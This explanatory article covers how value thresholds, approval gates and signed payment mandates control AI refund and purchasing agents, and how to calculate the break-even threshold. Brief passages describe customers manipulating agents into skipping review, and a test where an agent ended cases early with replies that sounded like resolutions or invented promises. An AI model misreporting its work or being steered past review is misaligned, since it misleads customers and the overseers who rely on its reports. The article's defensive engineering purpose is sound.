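# Escalation Thresholds for AI Agents in Business Processes: How Value Limits Are Set and How They Express Risk Appetite

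## Delegated authority and the escalation threshold

An escalation threshold is the amount of money above which an AI agent needs a person's approval to make a payment. For example, an online retailer might set a $200 threshold for an agent that handles refund requests by checking the order and the returns policy. When a customer requests $40 back for a kettle that arrived broken, the agent decides the claim is valid and pays without anyone at the retailer reviewing the case. When another customer requests $900 back for a sofa, the agent does the same checks and reaches the same conclusion, but its proposal goes into a queue for an employee to approve or reject.

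The invented retailer receives 20,000 refund requests a month. The agent settles 19,000 of them alone, and the other 1,000 go to an employee. Those 1,000 are 5% of the requests but about 40% of the money ($560,000 out of $1.41 million). Sorting by value is appealing mainly because it lets a small staff review a large share of the money going out.

### Act, ask or refuse

The retailer's refund desk is an agentic business process, a workflow in which an AI agent chooses actions, such as paying a refund, and carries them out through software tools. An older refund script would pay if a box was ticked and a date was in range. The agent reads a complaint in the customer's own words and decides what to do. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, finds no consensus on what defines an agent in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but says agents commonly plan, decide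 and act with a degree of independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. According to IMDA, most agents in companies are hybrids, with some freedom of action inside a set of fixed rules, and the refund agent's threshold is one such rule.

Escalation means handing a proposed action to a person, who decides whether it goes ahead. The value threshold is the amount above which this happens, so an agent with a $200 threshold can still pay exactly $200 without escalating.

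IMDA's framework describes four degrees of human involvement, ranging from a person approving every action to the agent working unattended, after which someone may audit it. A value threshold belongs between these extremes, where the agent operates and a person approves only the critical steps, such as a payment "above a predefined amount". Elsewhere, however, the framework lists making payments, with no minimum sum, among the irreversible actions for which a firm might require approval. Taken literally, that would set the retailer's threshold at zero and give its staff 20,000 reviews a month.

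The kettle and the sofa illustrate two of the three possible outcomes: the agent acts, or it asks for approval. It can also refuse, because some actions are off limits to it regardless of the sum or who would approve them. For example, the retailer might bar its agent from sending a refund to a bank account that wasn't used in the purchase. The customer's claim may still succeed, but an employee handles it from the start.

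IMDA's case study of the internal IT helpdesk at Dayos, an automation company, illustrates all three. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, and an engineer signs off before anything runs. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes.

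Dayos, though, set its limits by kind of ticket rather than by monetary value. A single monetary threshold allows only two outcomes. To add refusal, the retailer needs either a second, higher threshold or a rule about the kind of action.

### Schedules of delegated authority

Organisations used limits like this long before they had AI agents. A board cannot approve every invoice, so it lets managers approve some, and managers let their staff approve smaller ones. Glasgow Caledonian University's draft *Delegated Authority & Contracts Policy* (2024) defines delegated authority as the financial limits attached to individuals when they commit the university to spending, approve payments or sign contracts. A schedule of delegated authority lists these limits in a table, by post.

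Seattle's municipal water and waste utility publishes one for exactly the retailer's problem. Seattle Public Utilities, in *Refund for Retail and Wholesale Customers* (2020), sets out who may approve a refund:

| Post | Largest refund the holder may approve |
|---|---|
| Lead (supervised by management) | $1,000 |
| Manager | $4,999 |
| Division director | $19,999 |
| Deputy director | $49,999 |
| Chief executive, who is also general manager | No upper limit |

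Seattle Public Utilities filed the same schedule with the City Clerk in April 2026. In Seattle, the $900 sofa would never go above the lowest level of authority. But the decision-maker at that level is a person supervised by a manager.

Seattle Public Utilities' procedure also sets a $150 threshold for how closely staff check a refund, separate from the threshold that determines who approves it. Up to $150, staff check the refund against the balance on the customer's account. Above that, they also review the payment methods, charges and adjustments, and confirm that the city treasury posted the payments properly. Even small refunds are subject to review after approval, since the division director reviews refund transactions every month and the chief executive gets a report every year.

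Staff lower in the hierarchy have smaller limits. Under the City of Yakima's *Utility Services Division Adjustments Policy*, a service representative may adjust a bill for a water leak by up to $250, and anything larger needs a supervisor or manager. The same representative may correct a billing error of any size if a second staff member checks that the correction is reasonable. The city is apparently more concerned about staff being too generous than about them miscalculating. Limits in the University of Waikato's *Financial Authority Policy Appendix 1* range from NZ$250 for some secretaries to NZ$3 million for the chief operating officer. Each limit applies to a single transaction and only within an approved budget, which serves as a second control.

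Each level in these schemes delegates authority to the level below. At Glasgow Caledonian University, authority passes from the governing body through the principal and the executive group to deans and directors, who grant limits to their own staff. IMDA applies the same principle to AI agents. As a rule of thumb, a user should not be able to give an agent permissions that the user lacks. The agent becomes the new lowest level. If the retailer's refund supervisor may approve up to $1,000, the supervisor should not be able to give the agent a limit of $1,500.

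Under these schedules, too, escalation can depend on more than the sum involved. At Glasgow Caledonian University, even a decision well within someone's limit must go to the executive group if it would expose the university to more risk than its risk appetite allows.

Risk appetite has a fairly settled meaning. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that sets expectations for financial supervisors, defines it as the total level and types of risk that a financial institution is willing to take on, within its capacity, to achieve its objectives (*Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework*, 2013). Risk limits are measurable quantities that divide this total among business lines and categories of risk. The board avoids the term "risk tolerance" for simplicity, but Rittenberg and Martens, in *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (2012), use it for the variation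 an organisation will accept around a specific objective. One company in their paper wants loan losses to be no more than 0.25% of its portfolio, and expects significant corrective action if they pass 0.28%.

The retailer's $200 threshold falls short of a risk limit because it caps each payment but not the total loss. It still partly reflects the retailer's risk appetite. The UK Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021), which grades public bodies on a scale from "averse" to "eager", includes how much junior staff may decide in its description of appetite. In its example for operations, the averse organisation allows only limited devolved authority, while the eager one allows a great deal.

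### When the delegate is an AI agent

The clerk's limit in the old schedule was only part of the control, so giving the same limit to the agent does not reproduce the whole control.

The most obvious difference between an agent and a clerk is volume. If a clerk needs five minutes for a refund, the 19,000 requests that the retailer's agent settles alone would take about ten full-time clerks nearly 1,600 hours a month. Those clerks would make different mistakes. If one of them believes that the 30-day return window opens on delivery, when the policy counts from the order date, roughly a tenth of the cases are at risk, and a colleague may well notice. An agent with the same misunderstanding can apply it to every late return.

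The invented retailer's agent wrongly pays 2% of requests, which makes 380 wrong payments a month below the $200 threshold. The threshold limits the size of each payment but not the number of them. If the errors are unrelated, the losses are spread out and fairly steady. If they come from one misreading, they are concentrated in one kind of claim, and customers who discover the error can exploit it again. IMDA warns that agents act too fast for oversight to catch every unauthorised action before it does harm, and that an error in one step can grow in later ones, as when an agent invents a stock figure and later steps reorder stock based on it. However, a repeated error may be easier to fix in an agent than in human staff, because the retailer might be able to correct one instruction instead of retraining ten people.

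A human delegate also has something to lose. Staff who receive spending authority at Glasgow Caledonian University sign a form acknowledging that they have read the rules and will use the authority responsibly. The form means something because the person who signs it has a salary, a reputation and a career. A clerk may ask a colleague about an odd $190 refund even though the schedule doesn't require it, partly because being wrong would be embarrassing. The retailer can instruct its agent to be careful, but it can't dismiss the agent or dock its pay if the instruction fails. Accountability therefore falls to people, and IMDA places it with the organisations that deploy agents and the humans who oversee them, so in practice somebody at the retailer has to be responsible for the $200 limit.

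Approval ladders exist partly to stop employees from stealing, and an agent has no personal motive to steal. The danger comes instead from outside the firm. The consultancy Thoughtworks describes security tests of a Google protocol for agent payments in which researchers manipulated the information that shaped a purchasing decision. This kind of attack can change how the agent interprets its instructions while the wallet and signature still work exactly as designed.

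Thoughtworks also notes that experienced employees know why a spending rule exists and when people make exceptions to it, and that much of this knowledge has never been written down. A firm that turns its approval schedule into software copies the limits but not this knowledge. A limit that worked well for a clerk is therefore weak evidence about the right limit for an agent, even if the two have the same error rate in a test. The retailer has to calculate a new limit for the agent from the cost of its errors and the cost of a review.

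### Value thresholds and confidence thresholds

Besides a monetary limit, a business can set a confidence threshold, which escalates a case when the model's confidence score for its answer is low. The developer chooses the score, such as the probability the model assigns to its decision or a rating it produces when prompted, and sets a cut-off, say 90%.

The two triggers can give different results. If the photograph of the $40 kettle is blurred, the customer has two similar orders, and the model's score is 55%, the refund passes the value threshold but the confidence threshold stops it. The value threshold would stop the $900 sofa refund even if the claim were tidy and the score were 99%, which is high enough to pass the confidence threshold.

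A confidence score and a value threshold measure different parts of the risk. The expected loss on a refund is the chance that the agent is wrong multiplied by the cost if it is. A confidence score is meant to estimate the chance, while a value threshold uses only the cost. The invented retailer's agent is wrong 2% of the time at every value, so the sofa claim is no more likely to be a mistake than the kettle claim, but a mistake on it costs more than twenty times as much. If the retailer's staff review a hundred escalated refunds, they should expect about two bad ones, the same number as in a random sample of a hundred requests, but the escalated ones will be more expensive. A good confidence score would catch more mistakes per hundred reviews, since it would send reviewers to the doubtful cases.

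The main weakness of escalating on a confidence score is that the score can stay high when the model is wrong. An agent that has misread the return window may score 99% on every late return it wrongly pays, and a convincing forged receipt can have the same effect. These errors are also the most likely to repeat across hundreds of cases. The refund amount is stated in the proposed payment and doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and an auditor can check it a year later. If a firm could have only one of the two triggers, the value threshold would be the safer choice for large sums, where confident mistakes do the most damage.

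The retailer could use both triggers and escalate a refund when either one fires. Confidence scores also have other uses. Dayos records one for every ticket that its agent resolves alone, and a reviewer checks a sample of the records every two weeks, but the type of ticket determines how much freedom the agent gets. IMDA suggests showing the score to the person who has to approve an action. Thoughtworks would make control depend on whether an action can be reversed, as well as on value and uncertainty. Under that approach, some irreversible or regulated actions may need a person's explicit approval even when the sum is trivial and the model's confidence is high.

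## How the check works when an agent proposes an action

The retailer applies its $200 threshold with a gate, software that compares each action the agent proposes with the threshold before the action can run. This is possible because a language model can't move money by itself. To pay a refund, the agent writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a function (such as `issue_refund`) and the values to run it with. The gate checks this message before ordinary software can run the function.

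### A $900 refund, step by step

Suppose the agent decides that the $900 sofa claim is valid and proposes a refund on the order.

The gate first calculates how much money would leave the retailer. It takes the order number from the tool call and looks up the order in the retailer's order system, which records what the customer bought, what they paid and whether they have already had a refund. It doesn't rely on any amount in the agent's own text, which could be wrong because the agent made a mistake or a customer manipulated it. If the agent described a $900 refund as $90 and the gate checked the lower figure, the payment system could refund the full $900 without a review.

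The gate also looks up running totals, such as how much this customer has received this month.

Then the gate applies the rule. Since $900 is above $200, it saves the proposal and sends nothing to the payment system. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes one way to build this hold. The workflow pauses and generates a token, a code that identifies this one pending action. An approval application shows the case to a reviewer, and the workflow continues only when the application returns the token with the decision.

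The reviewer needs context as well as the amount. AWS recommends saving the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the data behind it and the possible consequences before notifying anyone, and highlighting the main factors so that the reviewer doesn't have to read raw logs. For the sofa, that might mean the order, the customer's photographs, the relevant line of the returns policy and the card that would receive the money.

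If the reviewer approves, the gate executes the saved proposal rather than having the agent propose the refund again, because a language model may generate something different the second time.

Finally, the gate logs the case. The log items AWS lists are the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the action, the decision and any further escalation. The retailer should also log the $40 kettle refund, which no one reviewed. Without records of payments below the threshold, it can't tell how many were wrong.

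### The rule in the gate

The retailer's rule could look like this:

```
amount = refund due on the returned items, in US cents
method = how the customer will receive the money

if the proposal breaks a fixed ban:               REFUSE

if all of these are true:
    amount is a valid number, and amount <= 20000          # $200
    the retailer can recall the money, or amount <= 5000   # $50
    confidence >= 0.90
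    running_total + amount <= cumulative_limit
then:                                             PAY

otherwise:                                        HOLD
```

The retailer and the $50 and 90% figures are invented. The ban comes first so that a reviewer never receives a request that nobody is allowed to approve.

The amount condition is the value threshold. It also requires a valid number, since the order system may be down or the record may be blank. The rule above allows a refund only if every condition is true, so missing information leads to a hold. A rule written the other way round ("hold if the amount is above $200, otherwise pay") could treat a missing amount as a small one and pay the refund.

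The second condition covers irreversibility. The retailer can cancel store credit until the customer spends it, but it can't cancel an instant bank transfer once the money is sent. A mistaken transfer is likely to cost the full amount, so the rule gives transfers a lower threshold. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* also sorts actions by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run and an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The middle tier would suit a retailer that wants to monitor refunds from $100 to $200 without delaying them.

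AWS's baseline is stricter than the retailer's rule, though. It requires approval for financial transactions and, like IMDA's list of irreversible actions, gives no minimum sum.

The confidence score is the only value in the rule that comes from the model, and the gate has no independent record to check it against. A low score can therefore add a review, but a high score can never remove one. AWS similarly says that fixed logic should make the decision and treat a model's risk classification as an optional input, because hostile text in a request could cause the model to label the request low-risk.

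Each condition after the first adds reviews to the 1,000 a month that the $200 threshold creates. The last condition, on running totals, catches small refunds that add up.

### Instructions in a prompt or software outside the model

Instead of using the gate, the retailer could write "ask for approval before refunding more than $200" in the agent's instructions. This takes a minute, and the agent would probably comply most of the time. But the model processes the instruction together with the rest of the conversation, so a customer's message could affect whether it complies. The gate only compares the refund amount with the limit, and the customer's messages don't affect that comparison.

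In version 1.5 of its framework, IMDA prefers deterministic limits, which always give the same result for the same input. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, IMDA would have the organisation block the tool instead of telling the agent not to call it. For OpenClaw, an open-source personal-assistant agent, IMDA similarly advises organisations to enforce approvals at system level where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a safeguard in its prompt. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content, where a model may be the better safeguard. A $200 limit is easy to write as a fixed rule, so the exception gives the retailer little reason to rely on a prompt.

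Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in the framework's case studies, uses a hard limit of this kind for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a credential that caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential before it runs and blocks any action the credential doesn't allow.

How much safer the gate is depends partly on how often agents break written rules. The best-known tests for customer service are τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench. *PolicyGuide* (2026) says that τ²-bench gives an agent a written policy and tools for an airline, a retailer or a telecoms company. Some tasks require the agent to act and others to refuse. The agent passes only if the final database is correct and a set of written checks is met.

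A pass rate on such a test doesn't measure how often an agent obeys policy. An agent can fail without breaking a rule, and Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, cites work in which τ-bench runs passed despite violating the procedure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) checks τ-bench conversations for specific violations, including refunds larger than the customer's payment and skipped security questions. ODCV-Bench, described in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), has 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with rules in the agent's instructions. A refund agent would face that conflict if its instructions told it to close cases quickly and also to escalate anything above $200.

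Mohammadi reports a small test on a simulated refund desk. The agent, running on the small open-weight model qwen2.5:14b, had a written procedure and tools for checking eligibility, issuing refunds and escalating cases. Of its 60 cases, 20 called for a refund and 40 for escalation because the customer wasn't eligible. An automatic checker found no faults in the 20 refund cases. It found faults in 13 of the 40 escalation cases, and 10 of those 13 ended without the required outcome. The agent went wrong on all ten orders that had already been refunded.

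This agent handled money well but was worst at handing cases over, the step that a threshold in a prompt depends on. The result is weak evidence about the retailer's agent because much stronger models are available and these escalations were about eligibility, not large sums.

Even a low failure rate could matter to the retailer. If its agent failed to escalate 1% of the refunds above $200, ten a month would be paid without review. If these lapses were random, they would do little harm, because at a 2% error rate only about one unreviewed refund every five months would be wrong. But lapses are not random when customers manipulate the agent into skipping review of fraudulent claims, and each of those lapses lets a wrong payment through.

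A gate would not have fixed the failures in Mohammadi's test, though. In all 13 cases the agent stopped early, and in some it sent the customer a reply that sounded like a resolution. A gate checks the payments an agent proposes, so it can't help a customer whose case the agent closes without proposing one.

### Checking the agent with a second model

Some firms have a second model judge the agent's work. Mohammadi tested this in the main experiment, using scripted refund cases. Mohammadi inserted one fault into each copy of a correct run, then compared a judge's verdicts on the faulty copies with its verdicts on the originals. The full set had 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones.

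One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. On four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the matching original runs just as often, so it wasn't detecting the faults. For example, a message telling the customer that the refund is on its way reads the same whether or not the agent checked eligibility first.

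The same model did far better when it was given every step and instructed to check each one. It flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6%, which for the invented retailer would mean about 700 false alarms a month. Eight fixed rules, applied without a model, also raised no false alarms and caught every refund that skipped the eligibility check or paid an unauthorised amount. They missed two kinds of fault completely, including promises the agent invented in its reply.

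The simulated refund tool paid whether or not the agent had checked eligibility, and Mohammadi says a real payment interface would do the same. This gives the retailer a reason to put the eligibility check in the gate, alongside the threshold, where it can stop a payment before it happens.

Invented promises are harder to stop. Even the judge that saw every step missed 41 of 50, and a payment gate doesn't check the agent's messages to customers. While the sofa refund is on hold, the agent might tell the customer that the $900 is on its way. The retailer could avoid this by having the gate send a fixed message that the refund is awaiting approval.

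The gate also has to be the only way to pay. If the agent holds its own payment credentials, or has another tool that issues gift cards, it can move money without passing the gate. AWS recommends enforcing the rule at the gateway the agent uses to reach its tools. IMDA advises testing restrictions by attempting actions they should block. An obvious test for the retailer is a $201 refund.

### Cards and mandates for agents that buy things

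The same mechanism limits agents that spend money. Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents*, a vendor's guide, describes card numbers that a business issues to an agent for a particular task. When the agent tries to pay, the card issuer checks the amount against the card's limits on single payments and total spending. It can also check the type of merchant, the region and the number of recent payments. If any check fails, the issuer declines the payment.

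A card limit therefore usually blocks a transaction over the limit, whereas the retailer's threshold would escalate it. The limit runs on the issuer's systems, so a fault in the agent doesn't remove it. In Ramp's description, though, the agent can request a card and specify its spending limit. The issuer checks the request against the organisation's policy, so that policy is the real restraint on the agent.

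Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* distinguishes an open mandate, which sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found, from a closed mandate, which authorises one specific purchase.

A sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* happens to use a $200 limit. The open mandate allows payment to one named merchant, up to 20,000 cents, and expires after an hour. The closed mandate is for $199. In a purchase of this kind, the steps are:

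1. The user approves the limits on a trusted screen, which produces the signed open mandate. The user can then leave.
2. The agent chooses a product, and the merchant signs a record of the basket and price.
3. The agent signs a closed mandate for that exact basket.
4. The company that supplies the payment details checks the closed mandate against the open one, and releases a payment token only if the purchase is within the limits.
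5. The merchant checks the basket against the user's conditions and starts the payment.

A $201 purchase would fail at the fourth step. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires deterministic code for these checks, even at a company that uses a language model for the rest of its role. It treats the shopping agent as "a potential attacker". The trusted screen can't use a language model at all.

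AP2 also has its own form of escalation. If the merchant or the supplier of the payment details can't tell whether a purchase meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase in person.

At the refund desk, one company runs both the agent and the check. Under AP2, businesses that didn't build the agent but may lose money if it misbehaves can run the checks. However, a valid mandate only shows that a purchase was within the user's limits. If an agent spends $199 on the wrong shoes from the right merchant, the purchase passes every check, just as a mistaken $190 refund goes through because it is under the retailer's threshold.

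AP2 is still developing, and version 0.2 added support for purchases made while the user is away. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for login standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would draw on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent to write standards for agent payments.

### How a gate can fail

A gate applies its rule consistently, so a mistake in the rule or the data affects every case it touches.

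The simplest mistake is to check the wrong amount. An order record may contain a unit price, an order total, the sum the customer paid after a discount and the refund due after a restocking fee. If a customer returns three $90 chairs and the gate reads the unit price, it compares $90 with the limit and lets a $270 refund through. The safest design calculates the refund once and uses that figure for both the comparison and the payment.

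Currencies and units cause similar trouble. A £180 refund passes a $200 threshold if the gate compares only the numbers, even though it is worth more than $200. Software often stores money in cents, so a gate that compares a refund of 900 dollars with a limit of 20,000 cents will approve it because 900 is the smaller number. AP2 requires a payment and its limit to be in the same currency, and defines the maximum as a whole number of cents. But the example beside that definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which in cents is about one dollar. The intended limit was presumably about a hundred dollars. This error would block legitimate purchases, but the reverse error would allow payments up to a hundred times the intended limit.

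An agent that retries a refund can pay the customer twice. Suppose the payment system sends $150 but its confirmation never arrives. The agent concludes that the refund failed and proposes it again, perhaps before the order system has recorded the first payment. Both refunds are below $200, so the threshold stops neither. The usual remedy is to give each refund a unique identifier and have the payment system ignore a second request with the same one. AP2 deals with a related problem by forbidding an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the last one, and a missing response doesn't count as a rejection.

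An action can also change between approval and payment. A reviewer might approve a $900 refund to the customer's original card, and the agent might then change the amount or the destination. If the gate records only that "the sofa refund" was approved, the changed payment goes out under the reviewer's name. The gate can prevent this by computing a hash of the approved proposal, a short code that changes if any detail changes, and checking that it still matches before paying. AP2 uses a hash to tie each closed mandate to the basket that the merchant signed. The gate should also look up the order again before it pays, since another employee may have refunded the sofa by phone during the wait.

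Some systems let a reviewer approve a type of action once, after which actions of that type need no further approval. AWS accepts this for routine operations if the approval covers a specific command, set of values or resource and someone can revoke it. It warns against approvals without these limits because they remove human oversight from a whole class of actions. An example at the retailer would be "always allow refunds for this customer".

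The last failure is approving a refund automatically when its hold times out. Every hold needs a time limit, or cases will sit in the queue indefinitely when reviewers are away, and a developer might choose automatic approval to keep the queue short. At the invented retailer, about 100 refunds above $200, worth $56,000 in total, arrive over a three-day weekend. If nobody is working and the time limit is a day, most of that money could go out without a review, and a fraudster who noticed the pattern could time claims for long weekends.

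IMDA suggests denying an action by default when the approval process fails, for example because no supervisor is reachable or no approval policy covers what the agent is attempting. The framework offers this as one of several optional ways to back up human oversight. AWS likewise says the fallback will typically be to block the operation, and recommends trying a second reviewer or a manager.

For a refund, the gate should block the payment without rejecting the claim. A customer with a broken sofa shouldn't lose $900 because the reviewer was ill, so the case should pass to someone else while the payment is on hold. The delay hurts the customer, but the retailer can still pay a valid refund late and may never recover money it paid out by mistake.

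## Calculating where the threshold should lie

The retailer's gate would enforce a limit of $50 or $1,000 as reliably as one of $200, so somebody has to work out which limit to set. The usual method is to compare the cost of a review with the average amount it saves.

### The break-even refund

The agent wrongly pays 2% of requests, so paying the $900 sofa request without a review loses 0.02 × $900 = $18 on average. A reviewer catches 80% of wrong payments, so a $4 review saves $14.40 of that $18. For the $40 kettle, the same $4 review saves only 64 cents.

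At some amount between $40 and $900, a review exactly pays for itself. The average cost of a refund is:

- without a review: error rate × amount
- with a review: review cost + error rate × (1 − catch rate) × amount

Reviewing is cheaper when error rate × catch rate × amount is greater than the cost of the review. The break-even amount is therefore:

```
threshold = review cost / (error rate × catch rate)
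          = $4 / (0.02 × 0.8)
          = $250
```

The retailer's $200 limit is a little low. It would be exactly right if reviewers caught every wrong payment, since $4 / 0.02 is $200.

The monthly totals show how much the choice matters:

| Threshold | Reviews | Wrong payments | Review cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | $28,200 | $0 | $28,200 |
| $1,000 | 100 | $25,000 | $400 | $25,400 |
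| $200 | 1,000 | $19,240 | $4,000 | $23,240 |
| $50 | 6,000 | $11,240 | $24,000 | $35,240 |

In the $200 row, nobody reviews 19,000 of the refunds. They add up to $850,000, of which 2%, or $17,000, is wrong. The other 1,000 refunds add up to $560,000, of which $11,200 is wrong, and reviewers miss a fifth of that, or $2,240. Wrong payments therefore come to $19,240. The 1,000 reviews, at $4 each, add $4,000, for a total of $23,240.

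The $50 threshold has the lowest wrong payments in the table but the highest total cost. A manager who tracked only wrong payments would choose it, which would cost the retailer $12,000 a month more than the $200 limit. Reviewing every refund would cut wrong payments to $5,640 but cost $80,000 in reviews.

The table has no row for $250 because the retailer's figures don't show how many refunds fall between $200 and $250. The omission hardly matters, because a review in that range costs $4 and saves between $3.20 and $4, so the retailer loses at most 80 cents on each one. Even with 200 such refunds a month, raising the limit from $200 to $250 would save at most $160 a month. Near the break-even point, a round limit that staff can remember is probably more useful than a precise one.

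Savings per review fall quickly as the threshold comes down. Reviewing the 100 largest refunds saves an average of $32 each, the next 900 save $6.40 each, and the next 5,000 save $1.60 each. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves more generally that each addition to review capacity is worth no more than the one before. It also proves that, for a fixed capacity, the cheapest policy is to review the cases with the largest expected savings and stop when the expected saving reaches zero, even if reviewers still have time.

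The same comparison can determine how thorough a review should be. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models chains of AI agents that can pass errors to each other. In that model, a stronger check is worth buying when its extra cost is no more than the loss from an error, multiplied by the chance of an incoming error that the check could remove and by the extra share of such errors it detects. Suppose the retailer could buy a $10 review that catches 95% of wrong payments. It costs $6 more than the ordinary review and catches another 15 percentage points, so at a 2% error rate it is worth buying for payments above $6 / (0.02 × 0.15) = $2,000. That would justify a second threshold, similar to Seattle's higher approval levels.

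### When the estimates are wrong

The retailer knows its review cost fairly well, but the error rate is an estimate that it has to get from audits. The break-even moves in inverse proportion to that estimate:

| Error rate | Break-even amount |
|---|---|
| 1% | $500 |
| 2% | $250 |
| 4% | $125 |

So a better agent earns a higher limit.

Underestimating the rate costs the retailer more than overestimating it. If the retailer keeps its limit at $250 and the true rate is 1%, it wastes at most $2 on each unnecessary review between $250 and $500. If the true rate is 4%, it loses as much as $4 on each refund between $125 and $250 that it fails to review, and there are probably more refunds in that lower range. Without a good estimate of the rate, the retailer should lean towards the lower threshold.

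The catch rate matters just as much. If reviewers catch only half of the wrong payments, the break-even rises to $400. A review that catches fewer errors is worth less, so it justifies its cost only on larger payments, even though weak reviewers may seem like a reason to review more.

Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. A convincing forged receipt may fool the reviewer as well as the agent, in which case review saves almost nothing, whatever the amount claimed. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes this point about AI outputs in general and recommends ranking cases for review by whether a reviewer can do anything about the error, as well as by its likelihood, its impact and the cost of checking.

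Review cost is the number that the retailer can change most directly. If putting the order, the photographs and the relevant policy together on the approval screen cuts the cost to $2, the break-even halves to $125. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, finds that the cost of checking work relative to producing it determines whether a tool is worth having under full review. The tool is worth having for extracting fields from a document, which is much quicker to check than to do, but not for judgement-heavy work, where the checker has to redo most of the thinking. A refund claim is quick to check if the question is the return date, but requires judgement if the question is whether the customer damaged the item.

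### Chow's rule and the equivalent confidence threshold

The break-even formula is a simple case of an older rule about when a machine should decline to decide. Chow (1957) studied character-recognition machines and assigned weights to their errors, rejections and correct readings. In 1970 Chow published the optimal rule for rejecting a case, now known as Chow's rule. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, in which the machine rejects a case when the expected loss from answering is at least the cost of rejecting. For the retailer, rejecting means escalating, and the expected loss is the error rate times the amount.

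Chow's rule is more often stated as a confidence threshold. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, which sets the threshold at 80%. The exact probability isn't needed, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

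DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the rule to language models that can act or hand over to a person. They prove that the cheapest confidence threshold is

```
1 − review cost / error cost
```

provided that the model's confidence is accurate. They assume that the person always gets the answer right. The retailer's reviewers catch only 80%, so its error cost is 80% of the refund. This gives a different threshold for each amount:

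| Refund | Confidence needed to pay without a review |
|---|---|
| $25 | 80% |
| $50 | 90% |
| $100 | 95% |
| $250 | 98% |
| $900 | 99.4% |
| $2,000 | 99.75% |

The $250 row matches the value threshold because an agent that is right 98% of the time at every value just meets the confidence required to pay a $250 refund. The table also shows that the flat 90% cut-off in the retailer's gate is correct only for $50 refunds. It causes unnecessary reviews of $25 refunds and is far too low for $900 refunds, although the value threshold sends those to review anyway.

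Research on cost-sensitive classification reached the same conclusion by studying fraud. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the basic principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting on the less likely possibility. It can therefore make sense to refuse a large card transaction that is probably honest. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives a separate threshold for each bank transfer. The bank should act when the probability of fraud is above the cost of investigating divided by the amount. In the paper's example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, so letting it through loses €100 on average, while investigating costs €10. The method is now routine enough that the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library,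 includes a worked example with fraud costs that depend on the amount.

In principle, the retailer could replace both of its triggers with one rule and hold a refund whenever (1 − confidence) × 0.8 × amount is more than $4. A $900 refund would then go out without review if the agent's confidence were 99.9%, and reviewers would have more time for doubtful $150 claims.

However, this rule needs probabilities that are accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. Suppose the agent reports 99.9% confidence on a group of $900 claims but is right on only 98% of them. Under the rule, the retailer pays them all without review, giving up $14.40 of savings on each to avoid a $4 review. Höppner and colleagues warn that their threshold needs true probabilities, and that a score that only ranks cases from most to least suspicious isn't enough. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*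 (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal once the probabilities contain errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and find that models left to choose for themselves escalate at very different levels of confidence. These problems are another reason to keep the gate's rule that a high score can't remove a review.

### A test in content moderation

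Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, used estimated costs to set an escalation threshold for content moderation, and tested it. A language model judged whether a text or video broke a policy, for example on hate speech or violence. A small statistical model then estimated the probability that the judgement was right, using signals such as the probabilities behind the language model's answer, its stated confidence, and whether it had called the case inconclusive. Cases with a low estimated probability were to go to a person.

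The team calculated the cost of a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by the hourly wage, and the cost of a missed error as the projected loss of future business from customers who leave because of such errors. A review cost about 64% as much as a missed error. The team then tested different thresholds on cases set aside for this purpose and chose the one with the lowest cost, which was consistently near 50%.

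The new method was compared with simpler methods that rely on a single signal from the model's own probabilities. One test used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on about 900 text decisions, 150 of them wrong. The best simple method escalated 331 cases and the new method escalated 148. The published figures imply that each caught about 100 of the 150 errors, so the new method needed less than half as many reviews to catch about the same number of errors.

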